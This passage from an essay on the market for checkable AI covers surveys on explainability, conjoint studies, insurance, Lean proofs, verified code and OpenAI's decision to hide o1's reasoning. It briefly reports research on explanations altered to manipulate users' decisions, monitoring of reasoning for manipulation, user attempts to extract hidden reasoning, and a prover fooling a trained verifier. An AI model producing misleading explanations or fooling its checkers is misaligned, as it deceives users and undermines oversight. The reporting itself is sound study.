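People wanted explanations when these didn't reduce accuracy, but leaned modestly towards accuracy when they had to choose. Based on the reported statistics, both slider averages were about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. If the answers followed a bell curve, which is only a rough guess, about 60% of them would be on the accuracy side.

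High stakes made people rate explanations as more important, but also made them move the slider slightly further towards accuracy. Both results fit the formula for a buyer's benefit, in which higher stakes favor the more accurate model unless the explanation helps people catch enough extra errors. The definition people read was about understanding how an AI reaches its decision, not catching its mistakes. They might have chosen differently if the less accurate AI had made its errors easy to spot.

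The slider also doesn't measure how much accuracy people would give up, because no point on it corresponds to a specific loss, such as five percentage points. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they measured attitudes instead of real choices, and that their definition of accuracy mentioned "mistakes", which may have made accuracy more attractive.

People's preference for accuracy over explainability depends on what the AI is used for. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry in 2019. The 36 jurors spent five days hearing experts and discussing four scenarios, then voted for one of three systems for each scenario.

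| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplant | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One group compared the transplant decision to a lottery: "When you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". A stroke patient, similarly, mostly needs the right diagnosis. In the other two scenarios, jurors wanted humans to be able to find biases and wanted people to learn from the decision, as a rejected job applicant can by using the reasons next time.

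The jurors, though, were imagining themselves as people affected by the decision, and those people rarely buy the software. For example, employers buy recruitment systems, and rejected applicants' wish for an explanation affects the price only if the law or the employer's reputation gives the employer a reason to care.

In contrast, Osaka University's *AI assistants offer challenging choice* (2024) reports that Japanese consumers put transparency ahead of performance when choosing AI assistants. This preference may not carry over to loans or diagnoses, because a mistake by an assistant like Siri usually does little harm.

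### Putting a value on explanations

The Japanese researchers used a conjoint experiment, a method from marketing that infers what people value from the products they choose. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, applied it to explanations themselves. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) They showed people pairs of explanations for a loan decision or an online advertisement. The explanations differed in three ways:

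- The format was either a ranking of the factors behind the decision or a counterfactual, which describes what would have changed it.
- The number of factors was three or six.
- The factors were specific, such as a particular website, or general, such as "sports websites".

The analysis gives each feature a number called a part-worth, and an explanation's total value U is the sum of its part-worths. In the standard version of the method, a person chooses explanation A over explanation B with probability

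1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B)).

The analyst finds the part-worths that best fit the choices people made. Among the 216 people in the first study, explaining a loan refusal with six factors had a part-worth of 0.461, and explaining it with three had −0.461. The difference is 0.922, so a person with average preferences would choose an explanation with six factors over an otherwise identical one with three about 72% of the time. The same calculation gives 66% for specific factors over general ones.

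In a second study of 960 people, respondents preferred rankings to counterfactuals when the lender approved the loan, but showed no clear preference when it refused. The result for refusals is compatible with the suggestion by the EU's highest court to use counterfactuals in those cases. The preference for six factors fits less well with the American guidance that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.

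A conjoint experiment can put a price on a feature if it varies price along with the other features. Ramon and colleagues didn't include price. If they had, and a $1 discount had been worth 0.1, the three extra factors would have been worth about $9. They also didn't include a level of accuracy or the option of no explanation, so their results show which explanation people like best when they are getting one anyway. Participants were also choosing on behalf of an imaginary customer.

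Two other conjoint experiments did include a cost. According to a summary by the Technical University of Munich, *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, But Not for Green AI*, a 2022 study of personal AI assistants, found that people valued explainability, but minor costs cancelled out its appeal. *Choosing the Future of Learning*, presented in April 2026, asked 1,705 people to choose between educational chatbots that varied in nine ways, including cost, accuracy and depth of explanation. Accuracy and the opinions of other people most influenced their choices.

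These results suggest that the public would pay something for an explanation, but not much. Small payments can still matter to a company with millions of customers, and might cover the cost of the cheap restrictions that lenders put on their models. They are unlikely to make up for a large loss of accuracy, particularly when the same customers care most about accuracy.

### What bank customers ask for

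Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026) covers a representative sample of 4,073 American adults, interviewed in September and October 2025. If an AI refused them a loan, 63% would want a list of all the factors and how much each one mattered, while only 5% would want just the decision. But 61% would want the same list if people had made the decision, so most of this demand has little to do with AI.

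Consumer Reports also asked what would make people more comfortable with an AI agent making financial decisions for them. A clear explanation came behind several other protections:

| Protection | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| A human who can override or stop the agent at any time | 47% |
| Approving each action in advance | 45% |
| Full reimbursement for the agent's mistakes | 44% |
| An easy way to undo its actions | 43% |
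| Knowing that someone has tested it for accuracy | 39% |
| A clear explanation of its decisions | 38% |

Some of these protections are substitutes for legibility. Reimbursement and an undo button reduce L, the loss from an error nobody catches in time, so a customer should pay less for help catching errors. A bank may find it cheaper to refund the occasional bad transfer than to buy a model whose mistakes are easy to see. Approving each action makes legibility more valuable, because a customer who has to approve a transfer needs some way to tell whether it is a good idea.

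People can't show these preferences through what they buy if nobody offers them a choice. Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance* argues that companies often bundle AI into existing services, so customers don't choose it explicitly. A customer picks a bank for its fees or app and gets whichever credit model the bank uses.

### When people can look at an explanation or pay for one

Experiments with real money are less encouraging than surveys. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real $10,000 loan. An AI had rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could choose whether to see the ratings and, in many versions of the experiment, an explanation of them. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% looked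 at the ratings but only about 45% looked at the explanation.

Participants who earned a bonus if the borrower repaid were more likely than others to look at the ratings and less likely to look at the explanation, especially when they knew it might mention race or gender. The difference almost vanished when the researcher replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. These participants seem to have avoided explanations that might make a profitable decision uncomfortable. A bank's loan officers could easily have the same incentive.

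In a second experiment, which removed the question of fairness, participants said how much they would pay for an explanation. An AI had labeled a loan as high risk, and the explanation would reveal whether the reason was the borrower's two years out of work. After naming a price, participants learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

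This should have made the explanation more valuable, because it could now show participants whether to discount the AI's warning. They should discount it if the gap had caused the label, since the AI would have misread a harmless fact, but not if something else had. Instead, the amount they were willing to pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when the experimenter walked them through this reasoning.

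The finding comes close to measuring demand for legibility. People undervalued an explanation that would have helped them catch an error. A professional who uses such a tool every day might learn the value of its explanations, but a buyer comparing products for the first time may not.

In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, Ben David and Tron used another game with real money to compare five kinds of explanation for financial advice. Explanations based on the model's accuracy increased adoption early in the game. Like a model card, those explanations can't show whether a particular piece of advice is good.

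### Can compulsory explanations hurt customers?

A government could require explanations if customers undervalue them. However, in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) use a mathematical model to argue that requiring full explanations can backfire.

Their model has two firms selling a product that relies on AI, such as loans. A regulator sets a level of explanation ξ, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). If explanations are optional, each firm first decides whether to offer them at that level. Both firms then choose their quality and finally their price. A customer's benefit from buying is

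V + θq − p − t(1 − ξ)|x − e|.

Here V is the basic value of the product, q its quality, θ how much the customer cares about quality, and p the price (p meant accuracy in the earlier formula). The last term is the customer's annoyance at a poor explanation, which depends on the distance between the kind of explanation that would suit the customer, x, and the kind the firm offers, e. In that term, t measures how much a mismatch matters, and a higher ξ shrinks the whole term. A firm's profit is its price times its market share, minus the cost of quality, βq², and explanations cost the firm nothing.

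The problem comes from competition. Suppose two equally good lenders explain their decisions in opposite styles, each has 1,000 customers, and each has spent €1,000 on quality. In this version of the model, the price each can charge is t(1 − ξ). If t is €100, the results are as follows:

| Required explanation (ξ) | Price | Profit per lender |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €50 | €49,000 |
| 0.9 | €10 | €9,000 |
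| 1 | €0 | −€1,000 |

As explanations improve, customers have less reason to prefer one lender's style, so the lenders compete on price. Up to a point, customers benefit from both better explanations and lower prices. With full explanations, though, neither lender can recover its spending on quality, so both leave the market and customers can't get a loan.

Regulation isn't necessarily harmful, though. Mohammadi and colleagues find that requiring a well-chosen level of explanation produces at least as much total benefit as making explanation optional, although the best level may be less than full explanation. When customers care much more about quality than explanations, a requirement adds nothing, because both firms are willing to explain anyway. The prediction that everyone leaves seems too pessimistic for real lending, where companies differ in their branches, speed and reputation.

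The model can't be used to tell whether regulation would cover the legibility cost, because it assumes there isn't one. It treats quality and explanation as independent, so a firm can explain everything without becoming less accurate. Mohammadi and colleagues defend this assumption by citing Cynthia Rudin's argument that the trade-off is a myth for structured data. The assumption is reasonable for lenders with large datasets, which lose little accuracy from monotonicity constraints, but not for a language model that loses 20 points. If better explanations reduced quality (q), a compulsory level of explanation would do the most harm to customers with a high θ, who care most about quality.

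The model also assumes that customers benefit from an explanation simply by receiving it, so a false explanation that satisfied them would benefit them as much as a true one.

### Companies and their insurers

Companies should be better buyers than consumers, since they can test products and negotiate contracts. They also say they care about explanations. According to a figure cited by the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 85% of businesses consider transparency critical to winning customers' trust. But in a 2024 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 40% of respondents named explainability as a key risk of adopting generative AI, and only 17% said they were working to reduce it.

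Consumer Reports blames incentives inside companies, where executives often earn rewards for adopting AI quickly and cutting costs. A manager who buys a fast, opaque system can show the savings this quarter, but it is much harder to show the mistakes that a checkable system kept from reaching customers.

Insurers have a stronger reason to care, because they pay for undetected errors. In the earlier example, 10% of the opaque model's answers were undetected errors, compared with 4% of the legible model's. An insurer covering those errors should therefore charge 60% less for the legible model, even though it is wrong twice as often. A discount that large could compensate buyers for a considerable loss of accuracy.

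To offer it, the insurer would have to measure how many errors the customer's staff catch. Insurance could reduce that number, since staff have less reason to check carefully when somebody else pays for mistakes.

Some insurers have so far avoided the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. Others sell cover specifically for AI. Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London that pays when a model performs worse than expected. Armilla assesses the model first, so this cover rewards reliable performance more directly than answers people can check. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. This gives developers a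 reason to keep good records and submit to testing, but they can do both without making individual answers easier to verify.

### Can buyers tell a good explanation from a persuasive one?

An insurer can hire experts to test a model, but most buyers have to judge it by what they see. Several experiments outside medicine suggest that they judge explanations badly.

People sometimes barely read AI explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that many participants didn't read the explanations in detail, contrary to the expectation that they would read closely enough to notice signs of bias in the AI's decisions. Their attention depended on how surprising the AI's output was. This is a serious weakness, because a wrong answer that matches the reader's first guess will get the least scrutiny.

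Explanations can also fool careful readers. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants did five practice problems with immediate feedback, then made decisions with the help of an AI and one of several kinds of explanation, including SHAP. The researchers used data on how people responded to the AI's predictions and explanations to model human behavior, then altered explanations to push people towards particular decisions. This worked, and people often failed to notice anything wrong with the altered explanations.

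In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found something similar without any deliberate manipulation. People judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

The best counterexample is a set of maze experiments that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023. An AI suggested an exit, and some participants also saw its route. On hard mazes, seeing the route made people less likely to accept a wrong exit, because following a line is much easier than solving the maze. The team argued that explanations often fail elsewhere because they don't make checking easier.

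This supports the distinction between legibility and explainability. People can recognize a sound justification when they can easily test it, as with a route through a maze. They do much worse when the explanation is a list of influential factors or a fluent argument, which they can only judge by whether it sounds reasonable. A buyer comparing two products may not know which kind of explanation each one offers.

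### What happens to the price of real legibility

When buyers can't judge quality, better products tend to disappear from the market. The economist George Akerlof showed this in 1970 with used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling them.

Suppose a customer would pay €20 a month extra for a model whose errors are easy to catch, and nothing extra for one that only looks that way (these numbers are invented). Making a model legible costs the seller €8 per customer, while adding persuasive explanations costs €1. If customers know that half the products on sale are genuine but can't tell which, they will pay €10 extra for any of them. The honest seller makes €2 and the imitator makes €9, so more sellers imitate. Once fewer than 40% of the products are genuine, customers will pay less than €8 extra and the honest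 sellers lose money.

In Akerlof's model, buyers know they might be getting a bad car. But customers reassured by a persuasive explanation may not suspect a problem, because they don't know about the errors they miss. They could keep paying for explanations that only seem to make outputs verifiable, while a seller that gave up accuracy to make its outputs truly verifiable would score worse on every benchmark and look no better in a demonstration.

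An outside body could solve this by measuring what buyers can't see. Consumer Reports has published a standard for AI in consumer finance that rules out black-box decisions, which could at least steer customers away from the most opaque products. A more useful test would give people a mix of right and wrong answers from each product and count how many errors they caught, much as OpenAI did with its 75 checkers. If such a test cost €100,000 and the honest seller had 50,000 customers, it would add €2 to the cost of serving each. The seller could then charge the full €20 and keep €10.

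## Machine-checked proofs and code

A buyer who can't tell a sound justification from a merely persuasive one can sometimes leave the checking to a program. This works in mathematics and in parts of software and chip design because people in these fields can state exactly what they want, and a computer can check every step of the proof that they got it.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Many AI companies use Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing at Microsoft in 2013. This is a complete Lean theorem with its proof:

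```
theorem odd_sum (a b : Nat) (ha : a % 2 = 1) (hb : b % 2 = 1) :
  (a + b) % 2 = 0 := by omega
```

The first line takes any two natural numbers, a and b, that leave a remainder of 1 on division by 2, so both are odd. The second line states that their sum leaves no remainder, so it is even. The second line also tells Lean to look for a proof with omega, a built-in procedure for this kind of arithmetic. If the 0 were a 1, omega would fail and Lean would report an error.

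The guarantee covers every pair of odd numbers, which no amount of testing could do. The customer doesn't have to trust the person or model that wrote the proof, because a small part of Lean called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules of logic. Even omega has to turn its result into a full series of steps for the kernel to check. A fluent but wrong argument, which might fool a doctor or a lawyer, produces an error message. In the formula for a buyer's benefit, d (the share of errors that the checker catches) is 1, and checking the proof takes no human time.

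Customers have to trust the kernel and the axioms, which are the assumptions a proof starts from. Lean also lets an author mark a step as admitted without proving it, so a careful customer checks that no admitted steps remain.

### When the theorem isn't what the customer meant

Lean can't tell whether a theorem is the one the customer wanted. Suppose a bank wants to prove that withdrawals never take an account below zero, and its programmer writes this:

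```
theorem never_overdrawn (balance withdrawal : Nat) :
  0 ≤ balance - withdrawal := by omega
```

Lean accepts the proof, but the theorem doesn't rule out overdrafts. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 30 − 50 as 0. The theorem would still be true if the bank's software paid out $50 from an account containing $30.

Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement and understand its definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. OpenAI's August 2026 release of ten mathematical results came with a list of 12 main theorems. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, a reader checking the translation into Lean can read those 12 statements instead of 249 pages.

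The formal statement may also cover only part of what a company announces. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to it in a stricter, smooth sense. The Lean proof establishes that a counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many, but OpenAI left that claim out of the formal theorem, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The Lean proof also takes a different route from the lead paper, so it doesn't check that paper's argument.

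With software, the statement to be proved is often harder to get right than the proof. The startup Harmonic sells a system that verifies code, and its product page, *Aristotle*, uses the Heartbleed bug of 2014 as an example. Heartbleed let attackers read a server's memory by requesting a reply longer than the message they had sent. A customer can type "The response is never longer than the request", and an AI model turns the sentence into a Lean theorem. Lean can't check whether that translation is accurate. The sentence also doesn't fully describe a working server, because a server that never replied would satisfy it.

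In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that specification has become the bottleneck as AI makes proofs easier to produce. They work for a company that sells formal verification services, so they have an interest in saying this, but the bank's theorem shows that the problem is real.

### Models that prove their own answers

A proof assistant is useful only if the model can write proofs that the assistant accepts. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this ability, using a much simpler checker than Lean. They trained a small language model, with 6.7 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and prove its answer correct.

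The greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. The proof consists of two integer multipliers, −1 and 3, which give −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the sum is correct. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so none can be larger than 6. If the model had answered 3, no multipliers would have worked, because adding integer multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

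Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the probability that the checker accepts its answer and proof. A checker has soundness error s if no prover, however powerful, can make it accept a wrong answer with probability above s. A model with verifiability β must therefore be right at least β − s of the time. The check on the multipliers uses no randomness, so s is zero and every accepted answer is right.

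One version of the model was trained on answers alone, another on answers with proofs, and a third on proofs that also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation. The table converts the reported percentages into results per 1,000 problems.

| Training | Right and proved | Right but unproved | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0 | 998 | 2 |
| Answers and proofs | 603 | 385 | 12 |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 967 | 19 | 14 |

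The second model gave the right answer 98.8% of the time, but its acceptance rate was 60.3% because it failed to prove the right answer on 385 problems. This is a loss of coverage, so it isn't comparable to the 20-point loss in the OpenAI experiment on school arithmetic. The second model's accuracy fell by only one percentage point, and the third model's by 1.2 points.

A loss of coverage does less harm because the buyer knows which answers have no accepted proof, and can discard them or pass them to a person. The buyer can't tell the first model's two wrong answers from its 998 right ones.

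Suppose that a right answer is worth 100, unproved answers are worth nothing and checking is free. The third model is worth 96.7 per answer. The first model, whose answers nobody checks, is worth 99.8 − 0.002L, where L is the loss from an undetected error. The third model is better than the first once L exceeds 1,550, or 15.5 times what a right answer earns. For the second model to be better than the first, L would have to exceed 19,750. Better training on proofs therefore greatly increased the number of buyers who would want the model, even though it slightly lowered accuracy.

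Nobody would buy a model for this task, because ordinary software finds greatest common divisors perfectly. The main commercial limitation is that somebody had to write the checker. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that self-proving models and similar systems all rely on hand-crafted checkers. The verifier in the OpenAI experiment was a trained model that could judge ordinary prose, but a capable enough prover could fool it. Lean avoids some of this work, since one checker covers anything that people can state and prove in its language.

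### Finding the proof first and checking it afterwards

A model doesn't have to write in Lean while it is solving a problem. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. Under the conjecture, waves can focus very sharply only briefly, so at a typical moment they focus much less sharply than in the worst case. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and finished a Lean version the next day, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026). OpenAI then published both.

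The work is done in the same order as with the separate rewriting model, but here the checker's reliability isn't in doubt. The model could find the proof in its own way, and the legibility cost was an extra day.

The extra time was also modest for OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion, can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that agents found the proof after about 88 hours, and that a different model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to put it into Lean, which is about 19% more time. The percentage increase in computing, which Leike uses to measure the performance tax, may be very different because the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once.

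OpenAI sometimes releases results before their Lean proofs are ready. On 6 October it released a broad range of results, many with Lean proofs, and promised to add more proofs, according to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Some arguments are also harder to put into Lean than others. The announcement that included local smoothing also included a physics result on the existence of certain quantum field theories. OpenAI asked a group led by the Nobel laureate David Gross to examine that result.

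This evidence does not show whether demand for checkable proofs changed how OpenAI trained its models. A company might train with Lean even if no customer ever asked for a formal proof, because Lean can grade any number of attempts without human help, which makes it a convenient source of training rewards.

A proof that Lean accepts can be very hard for a person to follow. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the paper for one of the ten August results explained routine preliminaries at length but buried the crucial idea in its fourth section, which would normally make him suspicious. Mathematicians have started rewriting AI proofs for themselves. After OpenAI published a proof that certain troublesome exceptions in number theory, called Landau–Siegel zeros, don't exist, mathematicians produced simpler and simpler versions, including a three-page one by the Cambridge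 undergraduate Kevin Barreto (Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*). Customers have to pay separately for this work if they want to use the idea elsewhere, but not if they only need to know that the statement is true.

### What verified code costs

Formal verification of software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source code libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents this as evidence that the method is now practical for ordinary projects. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or nearly 1.5 million per library.

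The theorems cover 239 entry points, the places where a testing program feeds data into a library. They guarantee that, in a simplified model of a computer, the program will exit normally for inputs under 64 MB, without a crash or a memory error (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026)). This guarantee is narrower than "verified" might suggest, because a library could meet it and still produce incorrect output, such as upside-down photographs.

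The best price estimate for a large formal proof comes from mathematics. In September 2026, Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, writing 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimates that the six billion tokens Claude used would have cost $300,000 at the list price of a comparable model. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had received £1 million to lead a five-year human effort at the same task.

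That works out at about 2.3 cents a line. If the library proofs cost the same per line, all 123 would cost about $4.2 million, or $34,000 each. This is a big assumption, because proofs about compiled code may be much more repetitive. A large company might be willing to pay $34,000 for a library in its main product, but the volunteers who maintain most open-source code couldn't afford it.

Even when proofs are easy to produce, they can't create demand where nobody can specify what a correct answer is. Proofs are useful in security because a simple property, such as memory safety, rules out many serious faults. Microsoft reported in 2019 that about 70% of the security flaws it fixed each year were memory errors, and Google later found a similar share among serious flaws in Chrome. But nobody can prove that a legal summary is fair or that a marketing plan will work, and much of what businesses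 ask language models to do is closer to these tasks than to checking for memory errors.

The value of a proof depends on the share of losses that its theorem covers. If faults in a program cost a company $1 million a year, and crashes account for $300,000 of that, a proof that the program never crashes is worth at most $300,000 a year, however certain it is.

### Who pays for verified output

People were buying formal verification long before language models could do it. Chipmakers want it because they can't easily fix a chip after selling it. A flaw in the Pentium processor's division led Intel to take a $475 million charge in 1994, and Intel later expanded its use of formal methods. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by verification experts at Galois, gives cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems as other uses, but describes the work as slow and error-prone even for experts.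 A 2011 supplement to aviation's main software standard lets developers use formal proofs in place of some tests. A proof that replaces testing saves money directly, unlike a manual or a model card.

The compiler CompCert, which the German company AbsInt sells, is a good example of how customers weigh performance against proof. A compiler turns source code into instructions for a processor, and CompCert comes with a machine-checked proof that its instructions do what the source code specifies. Its developers say the programs it produces run at about 90% of the speed of those compiled with GCC, a standard free compiler, using basic optimization. Leike thought a performance loss of roughly this size might be prohibitive.

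MTU Friedrichshafen, a German engine maker, used CompCert anyway, in control software for emergency generators at nuclear power plants. The software's estimated processor load was about 28% lower than with a conventional compiler. Developers of safety-critical software often limit a conventional compiler's optimizations so that inspectors can trace the output back to the source, and a proof makes that precaution less necessary. As with constrained credit models, the verified product can perform worse than the best unrestricted alternative but better than the one a cautious customer would otherwise use. CompCert shows that some customers will buy a verified product for this reason, although it isn't an AI system.

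There is much less evidence that customers pay for verified AI output. In January 2026, the math AI startup Harmonic was still offering its Aristotle system as a free beta and wasn't ready to announce how it would charge (Axios' *Nvidia investing in math AI startup Harmonic*, 2026). In October it extended Aristotle to the programming language C and the chip-design language Verilog, with usage-based pricing (KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification*).

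Harmonic names two users. Tensordyne, a chip company, used Aristotle to look for faults in its designs. DIII-D, an American fusion laboratory, gave Aristotle a research paper and a 254-word prompt, and in four hours Aristotle reproduced part of the laboratory's control software and verified its safety. Harmonic doesn't say whether either user paid. Both testimonials also praise speed and ease of use, so these users may value a quick way to find bugs as much as a guarantee that none remain.

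Aristotle returns each property as proved, refuted with a counterexample, or unresolved. The unresolved results are the coverage problem from the divisor experiment, now in a commercial product, and a buyer would want to know how often they occur for properties in their own code. Verification can also recoup its cost by making bold changes safe. Harmonic reports that it sped up LibTomMath, a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers, by 31% to 38% and proved that the new version meets the same specification.

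Amazon sells a cheaper kind of check for ordinary business answers, called Automated Reasoning checks, which became generally available in August 2025. A language model converts a document, such as a company's leave policy, into logical rules, which the customer can correct. When a chatbot tells an employee that she gets 20 days' leave after a year, the service translates that answer into the same logic and tests whether it follows from the rules. Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99% and has worked with the consultancy PwC on uses in regulated industries.

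Most of the remaining errors come from translation, since a solver can reason correctly from a rule that misstates the policy. The service works on answers from any suitable model, so the customer gets a real check without the model's developer having to change anything.

Investors are more enthusiastic than the sales evidence justifies. Harmonic raised $120 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $1.45 billion. &Truth, founded in early 2026 to prove that AI-written code is safe, raised $70 million (TrustList's *&Truth raises $70m seed to prove code safe with AI-built proofs*), and the London startup Sequent raised $2.2 million for a similar purpose (Dina, 2026, in *Anthropic’s Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*). This funding shows that investors expect demand, but it is not revenue.

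Harmonic built its system, Aristotle, around the Lean proof checker. Aristotle proposes each step of a proof, and when Lean rejects one, it goes back and tries another. Harmonic changed the design to make the output checkable, and this change goes deeper than the links and summaries that companies have added to legal and medical products. But Harmonic made it before setting any prices, so it was betting on future customers.

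## Checking features in general-purpose AI models

Harmonic could build Aristotle around a proof checker because all its customers want answers that Lean can check. Most AI products run on general-purpose models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the same few models to hospitals, banks, game studios and students. If lawyers and regulated companies want checkable answers badly enough to change how these developers train models, the developers' products should show some sign of it.

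### What customers can buy

| Feature | What the customer gets | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Exact passages from the customer's own documents | Software and added instructions, perhaps with some training |
| Reasoning summaries | A short version of the model's working | A second model or processing step |
| Activity logs | A record of requests, replies and the tools an agent used | Software around the model |
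| Confidence signals | The probability the model gave each token | The main model, with no extra training |

Anthropic's citations feature has the clearest professional demand. The customer supplies documents, and the service splits them into sentences before Claude, Anthropic's model, reads them. Claude marks the sentences that support each claim, and ordinary software copies them from the document as exact quotations with their locations, according to Anthropic's *Citations*. Claude therefore can't invent a quotation. The feature also can't cite a document that the customer didn't provide, according to Anthropic's developer guide.

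Suppose a property manager uploads a 40-page lease and asks when the tenant can leave. Claude answers "after three years" and quotes a sentence from page 12. The manager can check that sentence in a few seconds, but doing so won't reveal an amendment on page 31 that changes three years to five. Citations in legal research tools have the same weakness.

Anthropic (2025) announced the feature with testimonials from two companies that serve professionals. Thomson Reuters, which uses Claude in CoCounsel, had built its own citation system but found it very hard to maintain. Endex, which makes an AI agent for financial firms, said the feature had cut invented sources and formatting problems from 10% to zero. So demand from lawyers and financial analysts reached a developer of general-purpose models.

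It is less clear whether that demand affected Claude's training. The documentation mentions only extra instructions, the splitting step and the software that reads Claude's marks. In Anthropic's tests, though, the feature had up to 15% better recall (roughly, the share of the right passages it cites) than most systems customers had built themselves. Either special training or the splitting step could explain the difference.

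Activity logs need no training. OpenAI's software kit for building agents, for example, records each call to the model and each tool the agent uses. But a customer's log of Claude's work has a large gap. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that responses carry the full reasoning only in encrypted form, so a bank could store it but not read it.

Several of Anthropic's newer models also write progress updates when they work as agents, covering what they have found and what they will do next. The main model writes these updates, although the customer receives only a summary, so Anthropic may have trained it to do this for the reader's benefit. The models write fewer updates during long chains of tool use and at higher effort settings, so people get the least information about the longest and hardest tasks, where they probably need it most.

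Language models produce confidence signals as a by-product of generating text. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and some services return these probabilities. If a model copying an invoice total gives the digit 7 a 55% chance and the digit 1 a 44% chance, a clerk should check the invoice.

Token probabilities have become harder to get and less reliable. In 2025, Microsoft listed them as unsupported by reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before the last stage of training, but much less closely afterwards. That stage made the model more helpful and better at following instructions, which customers wanted, so in this case demand probably made errors harder to spot.

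### How OpenAI came to hide its models' reasoning

Visible reasoning is the best test of customer demand because reasoning models already produce what customers are asking to see, and showing it doesn't make the answers less accurate.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning from users. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage, and the chance to monitor the reasoning for bad behavior, such as manipulating the user. Monitoring works only if the model can express its reasoning freely, so OpenAI said it couldn't train the reasoning to follow its policies or suit users' preferences. It didn't want to show users reasoning that it hadn't trained in this way.

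This is a good argument against training the reasoning to please readers. It means that a developer that gave in to customer demand for tidy reasoning could make its models less safe. It is a weaker argument for hiding the reasoning from a software company that would accept it untidy.

OpenAI conceded that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages. To make up for some of them, it provided a summary and taught the model to repeat any useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer. This is the clearest example any of the three companies has described of changing the main model for the reader's benefit. But OpenAI did it to compensate for hiding the reasoning, and useful ideas aren't necessarily the ones that help a reader find a mistake.

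Developers objected to the decision, including the programmer Simon Willison. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, he took "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning. OpenAI also threatened to ban users who tried to trick o1 into revealing its full reasoning, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*.

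DeepSeek then showed that a company could sell a strong reasoning model without hiding its reasoning. In November 2024 it previewed a model whose reasoning steps users could read. *Reasoning Revealed* reports that the model got 52.5% on a hard high school maths exam, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's preview of o1, but warns that visible reasoning may make a model easier to manipulate. DeepSeek released the full model, R1, in January 2025, with weights anyone could download.

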